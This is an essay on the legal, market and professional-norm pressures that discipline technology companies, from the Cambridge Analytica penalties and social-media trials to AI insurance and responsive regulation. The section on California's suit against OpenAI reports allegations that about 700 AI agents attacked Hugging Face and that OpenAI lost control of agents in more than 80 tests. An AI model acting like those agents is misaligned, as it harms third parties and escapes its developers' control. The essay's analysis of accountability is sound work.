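Trout would require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. That insurer could pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because its rivals would benefit too. Trout doesn't expect insurance to do much about the largest companies' inability to pay for catastrophes, but thinks it could counter other problems, such as the race for market share and the overconfidence common in a young industry. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in this conclusion. The theoretical case can still be judged on its merits, and it depends on whether insurers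 can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

### Wrongs that should not have a price

Under every version of the incentive argument, a company can do harm if it is willing to pay. Suppose an employer prefers not to hire people of a certain race, and each rejection costs an applicant $5,000. If indulging the prejudice is worth $6,000 to the employer, a $5,000 tax on each rejection won't stop the discrimination, and the result counts as a net gain of $1,000. Most people would say the employer's satisfaction shouldn't count. An economist can leave it out, but only by making a moral judgement about which benefits deserve to count. Charging a fee can also weaken people's sense that they are doing wrong.

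In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect something a person has. A liability rule lets others take it if they pay an amount that a court sets. A property rule requires them to get the owner's consent first. The law can also forbid the owner to sell it, as it does with human organs. Corrective taxes and damages resemble the liability rule, because the people harmed cannot refuse.

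Charging for harm instead of forbidding it is acceptable for many accidents. A medical AI system that helps thousands of patients will misdiagnose some of them, and the only way to rule out every mistake is to ban the system. Making its owner pay for mistakes is a sensible compromise. Charging makes much less sense for deliberate discrimination, which a society can forbid without losing anything it wants to keep. A ban may also be better for an AI experiment that could kill millions of people, even if only costs and benefits matter, because the company could never pay for the damage.

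A company can legally continue a harmful activity if it pays the tax on it. If the activity is banned, a court can order the company to stop, and its managers may go to prison if they ignore the order. Defenders of pricing can reply that a ban is in effect a price too, since a company that breaks it usually pays a fine. This is partly true, and companies may well treat the fine as a fee if it is too low.

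People who agree about all this can still disagree about whether a charge could have dealt with Kogan's harvest of the friends' data. A dollar per profile might have been enough if the wrong was a small loss of privacy, but not if it was taking the data without asking, because paying afterwards would not have put that right.

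## How far customers, investors, insurers and courts have punished harm

A company can pay for the harm it causes even without a tax on that harm. Its customers can leave, its advertisers can spend elsewhere, and the people it hurts can sue. Some of this pressure has cost technology companies far more than most regulators' fines, but it has changed their products less than one would expect from the size of the losses.

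### Customers

In 2014 a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered every undergraduate $100 in bitcoin. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) used the giveaway to test how much effort people will make to protect their privacy. More than 3,000 students took part, according to Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers.

In one experiment, researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses. Students who were offered a pizza to share with those friends were noticeably more willing to hand over the addresses. Each student also had to choose a digital wallet, and some wallets exposed more to companies or the government than others. Simply changing the order of the options affected how private a wallet students chose, often against their stated preferences. Students who read reassuring information about privacy protection that had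 no bearing on the choice became less likely to avoid surveillance.

Athey said in the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017) that people seem unwilling to take "even very small actions" to preserve their privacy. If so, a company has little to fear from customers who dislike its data practices. But the experiment doesn't show that people value privacy less than a pizza. The order of a list affected the students' choices, which it shouldn't have done if those choices reflected how much they value privacy. The students also got the pizza for giving information about other people, much as in Kogan's survey, and a classmate's email address isn't very private.

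Facebook's users had a better reason to act in 2018. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults that spring, 26% of Facebook users said they had deleted the app from their phone in the past year, and 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. Many must have come back or used the website. Facebook's monthly users worldwide rose from 2.13 billion to 2.32 billion during 2018, and its revenue rose 37%.

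Customers can punish a company more effectively when they have a rival service to switch to. In January 2021 WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, told users to accept new privacy terms by 8 February or lose access. Telegram, a rival, said it gained 25 million users in three days. WhatsApp kept the new terms but postponed the deadline to May and used the extra time to explain them.

People also stay on a service they dislike because everyone else is there. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would want to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students stayed on it. But on average they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A company would be wrong to conclude from its user numbers that these students were content, and no student could correct that mistake by leaving on their own.

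### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Previously apps could do this unless the owner found a setting to stop them. Most people refused. Flurry, an analytics company, estimated that about 4% of American users agreed in the first weeks, and about a quarter of users worldwide a year later. Other estimates are higher, partly because they count only people who saw a prompt.

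Refusing an app's request on an iPhone takes one tap, and the button is as easy to find as the one for agreeing. Most people refused when it was that easy, which suggests that they care about privacy.

Meta told investors in February 2022 that Apple's limits on tracking iPhone users would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion. The expected loss was twice the FTC's 2019 penalty, and it did not depend on Meta having broken any law. Meta's shares fell 26% the next day, although it had also reported a fall in daily users and growing competition from TikTok.

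Meta kept selling targeted advertising, but it rebuilt its system to predict people's interests from less data about each person, and it encouraged advertisers to send it their customer records directly. Some advertisers moved money to Google, Amazon and Apple itself, which can target people based on how they use those companies' own services. Meta's revenue fell 1% in 2022 and rose 16% in 2023.

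Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 British iPhone apps before and after Apple stopped apps from reading a phone's advertising identifier without permission. The apps contained about as many tracking tools as before, and a few had started to identify phones by other means, which Apple's rules forbid.

Apple's tracking prompt may still have prevented some harm. In a 2023 study, Bo Bian and colleagues compared US zip codes and found that a 10% larger share of iPhone users was associated with a 3.2% fall in financial fraud complaints after Apple introduced the prompt. iPhone owners tend to be richer, so the researchers had to separate the prompt's effect from other differences between zip codes. But the study is rare evidence that less tracking reduces a measurable harm.

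Apple had commercial reasons for acting, since it sells phones partly on privacy and has its own advertising business. France's competition authority fined it €150 million in 2025 over how it applied the tracking prompt. A rival like Apple can impose a large cost on a business built on surveillance, but only where it controls something that business depends on, and it will choose which harms to act on according to its own interests.

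### Advertisers

Advertisers are Facebook's paying customers, so they are likely to have more influence over it than its users. In late June 2020, Facebook's shares fell 8% on the day Unilever said it would stop advertising there. In July, more than 1,000 advertisers joined Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign by civil-rights groups to make Facebook remove more hate speech.

The boycott barely affected revenue. Facebook said that sales in the first three weeks of July were growing at about 10% a year, roughly as fast as in the previous quarter. It had millions of advertisers, most of them small businesses that depended on it during the pandemic. The top 100 advertisers provided only 16% of revenue. If all 100 had stopped advertising for a month and nobody else had bought the space, Facebook would have lost about 1.3% of a year's revenue (16% ÷ 12).

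Facebook did make concessions. It agreed to an outside audit of some of its content controls, created a senior civil-rights role, and began to label rule-breaking posts that it left up because they were newsworthy. The companies' public disapproval probably influenced Facebook more than their money did.

Twitter, later renamed X, depended much more on big brands. Many stopped advertising there after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. X didn't restore the moderation they wanted. In August 2024 it sued an advertisers' association over what it called an illegal boycott, and the association closed its programme on harmful content two days later. An owner willing to lose money can outlast a boycott that would force most public companies to give in.

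### The trials over social-media design

American law protects internet companies from most claims about what their users post. In 2026 lawyers for young people got around this by suing over features the companies had designed, such as autoplay and infinite scrolling.

The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said compulsive use of social media in childhood had worsened her mental health. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports an award of $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

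Six million dollars is trivial to Meta, but thousands of similar suits were pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs won as much, they would receive $18 billion, though that is far from certain. Meta and YouTube have both appealed, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) notes that they questioned throughout the trial whether the case intruded on their protection from liability for users' posts. Researchers also disagree about how much social media contributes to mental illness among teenagers in general, which a verdict about one woman can't settle.

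No later case in Los Angeles had produced a verdict by early December. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two plaintiffs chosen for trial either settled or dropped their claims. In the trial that began in October, Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and Snap did the same during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Settling compensates a plaintiff sooner, but other families and companies don't learn what a jury would have decided.

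State governments have obtained more. This table shows where the main cases against Meta stood in early December:

| Case | Money | Changes to products | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles (also against YouTube) | $6 million, 70% from Meta | None ordered | Both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | 90-hour monthly limit for under-18s, warnings, limits on AI chatbots | Meta said it would appeal |
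| Settlement with 48 states and several territories | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion | Two-hour daily limit, night-time block and others | Approved in August |
| New Mexico, Cambridge Analytica | $25 billion | None announced | Meta said it would appeal |

In the New Mexico child-safety case, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in March. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then found that the company had created a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights the whole community shares. He applied the externality argument, comparing the psychological harm to children with a factory's pollution, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards addressing the harm (Education Week, 2026).

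PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge refused to make Meta redesign the algorithms that recommend posts. The product changes he did order apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline.

The multistate settlement goes further than the order because its limit of two hours a day comes to about 60 hours a month, though parents can switch the limit off. Under the terms set out in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), Meta must also block teenagers' access from midnight to 6 a.m., interrupt them after 15 minutes of continuous use, stop notifications during school hours and check ages more thoroughly. An independent auditor will examine whether the measures work.

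A limit like this could drive teenagers to TikTok, so the settlement addresses competitors too. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar restrictions and paying a matching amount, which gives the states a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to pursue those companies. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms, Meta's daily limit drops to an hour on each platform and the night-time block lengthens. Strict limits are less risky for Meta if its competitors have them too, because it would otherwise lose customers to less careful companies.

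The money is a weaker deterrent than it looks because Meta will pay it over ten years. Even $17.1 billion comes to $1.71 billion a year, about three days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The restrictions mostly limit how long teenagers spend on the apps. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in the case, told Newsday (2026) that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm", and compared it to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day. Nobody yet knows whether the agreement will improve teenagers' health.

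### A $25 billion bill for Cambridge Analytica

Twelve years after Kogan's survey, a New Mexico court imposed the largest penalty so far for the affair. In September 2026 a jury found that Facebook had misled the state's residents about how it handled their data. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that jurors counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of about $219 billion. The judge, Francis Mathew, set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $569 per violation. Meta had argued for at most $3.4 billion.

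A penalty that arrives 12 years late has lost much of its force. For a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, $25 billion in 2026 is worth about $8 billion in 2014:

$25 billion ÷ 1.1¹² ≈ $8 billion.

Facebook's revenue in 2014 was only about $12.5 billion. If executives had seen even a one-in-ten chance of this bill, they would have had good reason to immediately stop developers from accessing data about users' friends. They had no reason to expect it, because nothing comparable had happened to a technology company.

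The amount Meta owes also grows by 15% a year until it pays, which adds $3.75 billion in the first year. This discourages a company from appealing just to delay payment. The appeal may well succeed in part, because the size of the penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

Other states valued the same conduct very differently. Minnesota's share of the August settlement included an extra $8.5 million for its Cambridge Analytica claims, or about $1.50 per resident. A law professor quoted in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) put New Mexico's award at about $12,000 per resident. Minnesota settled and New Mexico won at trial, but a gap of 8,000 to one can't reflect a difference in harm. Such numbers give a company very little help in predicting what a privacy violation will cost. New Mexico's residents won't receive the money directly,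 because the state's constitution sends it to education.

### Investors

New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if its share price suffered. After the ruling the shares traded 2% higher, a gain of about $36 billion for a company worth $1.8 trillion, and more than the penalty. By the state's own test the penalty had not worked, although investors may have feared a larger award or expected the appeal to succeed, and Meta was due to report its quarterly results later that day. Meta's shares also closed up about 1% on the day of the August settlement.

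Facebook's shares fell about 18% in the ten days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, but they had recovered by mid-May. In July they fell 19% in one day, cutting the company's value by $119 billion, after Facebook warned that revenue growth would slow and expenses would rise, partly because it was spending more on safety and giving users more choice about their data. Slower growth was probably investors' main worry, but investors who sell when a company spends money on safety discourage the changes the scandal was supposed to bring about.

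Investors seem to impose more discipline when a breach damages the company itself. Equifax, a credit-reporting firm, lost about a third of its market value within days of admitting in September 2017 that thieves had taken data on more than 140 million people. Its chief executive left the same month. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues studied cyberattacks on American companies and found that share prices fell significantly, by about 1% on average, when thieves took customers' financial information. These companies tended to cut the chief executive's bonus and strengthen their risk management. Their conduct did change, but in response to thefts that companies also want to prevent. Shareholders have little reason to punish a company for selling advertising based on personal data, because they profit from it.

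A company can promise at the outset to serve more than its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public-benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to do so, which leaves out people harmed by the company's products. A company can also drop the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

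When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions that go beyond its public-benefit legal form and let a safety committee halt the release of a model. But the break-in at Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI was still testing. There is also little public evidence that the public-benefit form has made any AI company give up something profitable.

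### Suits over chatbots and self-harm

The early suits against chatbot makers make similar claims about design. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company had designed a product that drew him into harmful dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. The ruling matters to the whole industry because a company is much harder to sue if its product counts as speech.

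Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. No court decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility and said Raine had misused the product. But it announced parental controls within days of the suit and introduced them the next month.

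These changes came faster than any that the social-media lawsuits achieved, though regulators and state legislators were pressing the companies at the same time. They also cost less, because teenagers are a small part of OpenAI's business, while the time they spend scrolling is part of what Meta sells to advertisers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over July's attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta accuses the company of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about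 its safety practices. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in itself. Its spokesperson said the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That other laboratories have found the same problem is a weak defence if the allegation about undisclosed incidents is true.

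California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's business and the foundation that controls it. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If it instead counted every Californian who read a misleading statement, and 10 million had, the total would be $50 billion. The New Mexico judgment shows that a court may be willing to count every reader and then reduce the total.

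The other remedies may matter more. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. Like New Mexico in the child-safety case, he calls the company's conduct a public nuisance. This would let a judge impose safety rules on one developer without waiting for Congress or the legislature. But the judge would have to decide what counts as a safe test of an AI agent, which the industry hasn't settled.

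Four days before Bonta sued, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a much broader suit, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models at five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs usually have to show that they lost money or property before they can use that law, which will be difficult for the nonprofits because the harm they fear most hasn't happened.

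### Europe's new product liability rules

Victims in the European Union will soon be able to sue over defective software without proving that anyone was careless. A revised product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law written for physical goods and explicitly covers software, including AI. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

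A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Two features make this easier when the product is an AI system:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut this.

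A company also remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the product, for instance through updates. This suits software much better than the old rule, which was based mainly on the product's condition when it left the factory.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover discrimination or a loss of privacy on its own. Someone hurt by a faulty medical AI could therefore claim compensation under it, but a job applicant rejected by biased software or a Facebook user whose likes Kogan's app accessed through a friend couldn't.

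In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, for some of those cases. It would have applied to claims based on fault, and could have covered discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the system did. Industry groups thought the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the product liability rules. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rejected applicant must now rely on national law and discrimination rules, often without access to the evidence.

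### Insurers

Insurers may have to pay for these suits, and many have so far tried to avoid the risk. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion for AI, meant to remove almost any AI-related claim from several kinds of business policy. In January 2026, a company that writes standard wording for American insurers began offering clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

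Insurers that exclude AI harms from their policies warn businesses that AI is risky, but they treat careful and careless businesses alike. Exclusions can also leave victims worse off, since a small company that loses its cover may be unable to pay them.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against a safety standard it helped write and links insurance to the result. These policies could reward safety, because the insurer examines the system before setting a price. But they are new, and nobody has published evidence that the companies buying them do less harm.

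Cyber insurance gives some idea of what might follow. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, insurers raised prices and began requiring precautions such as a second login step. An insurer can check for that in minutes, but a developer's test environment is much harder to judge, and OpenAI evidently misjudged its own.

The largest developers may be too big a risk for insurers. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. A judgment the size of New Mexico's would be more than 80 times OpenAI's reported cover.

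## How law, norms and incentives strengthen or weaken one another

Meta's August settlement with the states combines a large payment, limits on how long teenagers can use its apps, and an independent auditor. The states evidently expected these measures to work better together. But remedies can also weaken one another. A fine can make people feel less obliged to behave well, and a company's promise can make a law seem unnecessary.

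### A fine that made parents later

In 1998, a teacher at each of a group of private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, had to stay past the 4 p.m. closing time whenever a parent was late. The parents' contract set no penalty for lateness. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested the effect of a fine by counting late arrivals at ten centres from week 1 to week 20. In week 5, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of 10 minutes or more, while the other four charged nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

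These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published figures:

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres that introduced the fine, and removing it didn't bring the old behaviour back within four weeks.

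One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse. Once the fine put a price on it, they bought as much as they wanted, and they kept thinking of it that way after the fine ended. The other explanation is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The fine led them to believe that nothing worse would happen. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

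If the fine destroyed a norm, even a temporary penalty can do lasting damage, but if it only reassured parents, a regulator can avoid the problem by keeping a harsher penalty in reserve.

The fine was also small. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came after 4:30, so the fine was roughly the market rate for childcare. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Their result is a warning about small penalties, such as those in New York City's hiring law. An employer that would have commissioned an audit out of respect for the law might instead treat the penalty as the price of skipping it. But a fine can displace a norm only if the norm exists. Facebook's open policy was to give developers data about users' friends, so there was little sense of guilt for a fine to weaken.

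### Promises that make a law seem unnecessary

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing assume that voluntary promises can hold off regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. When companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

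The experiments are good evidence of what people say they want, but they didn't measure whether legislatures drop bills. The AI companies' September accord with President Trump is a partial test, since most of the leading American developers signed it. Two months later, California sued one of them anyway. Congress hasn't passed a general AI law, but it hadn't passed one before the accord either.

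Displacing a law isn't always bad. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation can be cheaper than government rules, though the benefits depend on companies meaning what they promise. Suppose that a law would prevent 80% of some harm and has a 50% chance of passing. On average it prevents 40%. A voluntary programme that prevents 30% is worth having as long as the law's chance of passing stays above 20%:

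0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%.

If the programme prevents only 10% of the harm, it becomes counterproductive once the law's chance of passing falls below about 43%. A weak promise can therefore do damage even if it dissuades only a few legislators from supporting the law.

### The pyramid of sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *The Benign Big Gun*, argue that a regulator can threaten severe penalties and still keep the goodwill of companies that mean to comply. Their reasoning has four steps:

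1. Most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, but some obey only when it pays. The same executive can think either way at different moments.
2. Companies that care only about profit will exploit a regulator that never punishes.
3. A regulator that mostly punishes spends its money in court and insults people who wanted to comply. They then look for loopholes.
4. The regulator should therefore begin with persuasion, get tougher if a company cheats, and ease off when it complies.

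Braithwaite's fieldwork supports the claim about mixed motives. Even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, profit-making nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements. Some managers said they did so because the law required it, and others because they agreed it was best for the residents. These homes don't fit well with Vardi's premise that companies won't give up profit for ethical reasons, although improving care didn't require them to close.

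Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, gives an example of the steps a regulator might take: persuasion, then a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the loss of the company's licence. He draws these as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, because most cases should end there. The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station's owners know that. The threat of losing the licence gives companies a reason to cooperate at the start.

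This would also solve the day-care centres' problem, at least if parents were responding to information. They couldn't treat the fine as a price if anyone who kept paying it eventually lost their child's place.

The threat works only if the regulator comes back. A company that expects to deal with it only once has much less to fear.

The evidence that the pyramid works is mixed:

- Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reviews 24 cases. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten it made no difference or the result depended on how people applied it. Only half of the successes came with numbers.
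- Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked companies how an agency had treated them. They found little sign that it responded to cheating and cooperation in the way the theory recommends. Where it did, there was a small amount of evidence that companies' behaviour improved, but their attitudes didn't.
- Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, pooled 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. Among strategies used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not consistently. New laws and punishment did not.

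Eight successes and six failures is about what chance would produce. But these cases mostly test whether officials can carry out the strategy, which is difficult because inspectors need training to use their discretion consistently, and companies that don't know the rules may mistake escalation for bullying. The pyramid may be a sound idea, but agencies seldom manage to follow it, so it is of little use to most of them.

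American privacy enforcement lacks several steps of the pyramid. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, and it can't revoke a software company's licence because software companies don't need one. The nearest equivalent is an order to stop using a product. In 2023, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition to watch its shoppers.

### When a court adopts a profession's standard

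Norms can also supply the detailed standard of careful work that the law lacks. Under the Bolam test, which comes from a 1957 English case, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors, even a minority of the profession, accepts what the doctor did as proper. This gives the court a standard it couldn't have written, and doctors who ignore that standard may have to pay damages.

American courts judge doctors and lawyers by whether they followed their profession's customary practice, Choi explains, instead of by what a reasonable person would have done. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, using this test for AI developers would give ethical principles new legal force. Sharma (2025) replies that a new legal test alone is unlikely to reform AI development, because developers lack the self-governing institutions that enforce a profession's standards. Sharma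 adds that Choi doubts the test suits AI engineers.

The danger of the Bolam test is that the profession may set a low standard. In 2014 a developer could have defended taking the data of users' friends as customary, since Facebook's tools offered it. Ordinary negligence law does not always accept common practice as a defence. In 1932 an American court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts, even though few tugs carried them. English judges have also stopped applying the Bolam test to whether a doctor properly warned a patient about risks.

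### How health-care ethics and law came to support each other

*Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021) argues that it is wrong to treat ethics and law as competitors for control. Its model is British health care. Until 1995 the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, mainly issued lists of misbehaviour for which a doctor could lose their registration. It then began to publish guidance on good practice, which gave the profession positive duties that patients and courts could hold it to.

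Law in turn limits what doctors may decide alone, without replacing their judgement. If a hospital wants to detain a psychiatric patient for a long time, a tribunal, which must include people from outside the profession, has to check that the detention is justified.

Delacroix and Wagner want computing to develop in the same way, with professional bodies that consult the public and can punish their members. They point out that medicine's institutions got effective powers only fairly recently, so computing's weak ones needn't stay weak. But their account is a history and an argument, and it doesn't measure whether patients became safer or separate the effect of better guidance from that of stricter law.

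Quebec's attempt to extend engineers' licensing rules to computing shows how hard such rules are to apply. The bill its government proposed in 2019 could have covered almost any software, and a coalition that included Microsoft and the AI company Element AI lobbied against it. Delacroix and Wagner would start with a short list of high-risk uses and expand it slowly. They suggest including software that uses personal data in election campaigns, which would have covered Cambridge Analytica's business.

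### An audit that needs all three remedies

An audit of hiring software shows how the remedies can depend on one another. Suppose that a tool unfairly rejects women, and that keeping it saves an employer $400,000 compared with fixing it. The employer has a financial reason to fix the tool only if

a × d × L > $400,000,

where a is the chance that anyone audits the tool, d is the chance that the auditor finds the bias and reports it, and L is what the report then costs the employer. Regulation mainly raises a, by making the audit compulsory. Professional norms raise d, because a conscientious auditor insists on good data and won't sign a misleading report. Damages, fines and lost customers make up L.

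| | a | d | L | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three remedies | 80% | 90% | $1 million | $720,000 |
| No legal duty to audit | 5% | 90% | $1 million | $45,000 |
| No professional norms | 80% | 20% | $1 million | $160,000 |
| Little financial penalty | 80% | 90% | $50,000 | $36,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the structure is realistic. The three quantities multiply, so a very low value for one can make the other two almost useless. New York City's law required audits, but there was no minimum standard, no profession of auditors and little penalty, and few employers posted an audit.

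A strong remedy can sometimes make up for a weak one. Even with lenient auditors, the employer would fix the tool if a bad report cost it more than $2.5 million. But a loss that large would also give the employer more reason to look for an auditor who won't find anything, so raising L could lower d.

Changing how auditors are paid can lead them to report more honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An economic incentive therefore produced some of the honesty one might expect from professional ethics, but it relied on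 a regulator to run the scheme and on existing legal limits.

### The case against combining remedies

People who want a single remedy can reply that overlapping duties let everyone avoid blame. If the hiring tool is biased, the employer can point to the audit, the auditor can blame poor data from the employer, and the regulator can say that both followed the procedure. This happens in medicine too. Delacroix and Wagner cite the legal scholar José Miola, who describes cases in which the law and medical ethics each leave a decision to the other.

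The pyramid has the same weakness when several bodies share it. An inspector can easily move from a warning to a fine, but may have to persuade a prosecutor or another agency to take the next step. Regulatory Frontlines quotes the sociologist Carol Heimer, who found responsiveness harder to achieve at each higher level of a system with "shared and interlocking jurisdictions".

Combining remedies also costs more. Using remedies together often gives the best result in Shavell's model, but sometimes by only cents per company, and running a second remedy could easily cost more than that. Audits can also overlap. If one audit finds 60% of serious flaws, a second that works independently would find 60% of the rest, raising the total to 84%. If the second audit repeats the same test on the same data, the employer pays for it but the total stays at 60%.

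The most serious objection to combining remedies is that each party may wait for the others, whereas with a single remedy it would at least be clear who was responsible for a delay. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. AI seems especially prone to this. Courts can't easily apply a professional standard until developers agree on one, and developers have little reason to agree until courts start holding them liable. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly because standards bodies hadn't finished their work.

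These are good reasons to avoid a vague mixture of remedies, but no single remedy would have fixed the hiring tool in the example unless it was very strong. Legislators can reduce the waiting by setting a simple rule that applies if the industry has no standard by a certain date, though they may postpone the date instead, as the EU's experience shows. They can reduce the blame-shifting by keeping the employer liable even when its tool passes an audit, but an employer that gets no legal protection from a careful audit has less reason to pay for one.
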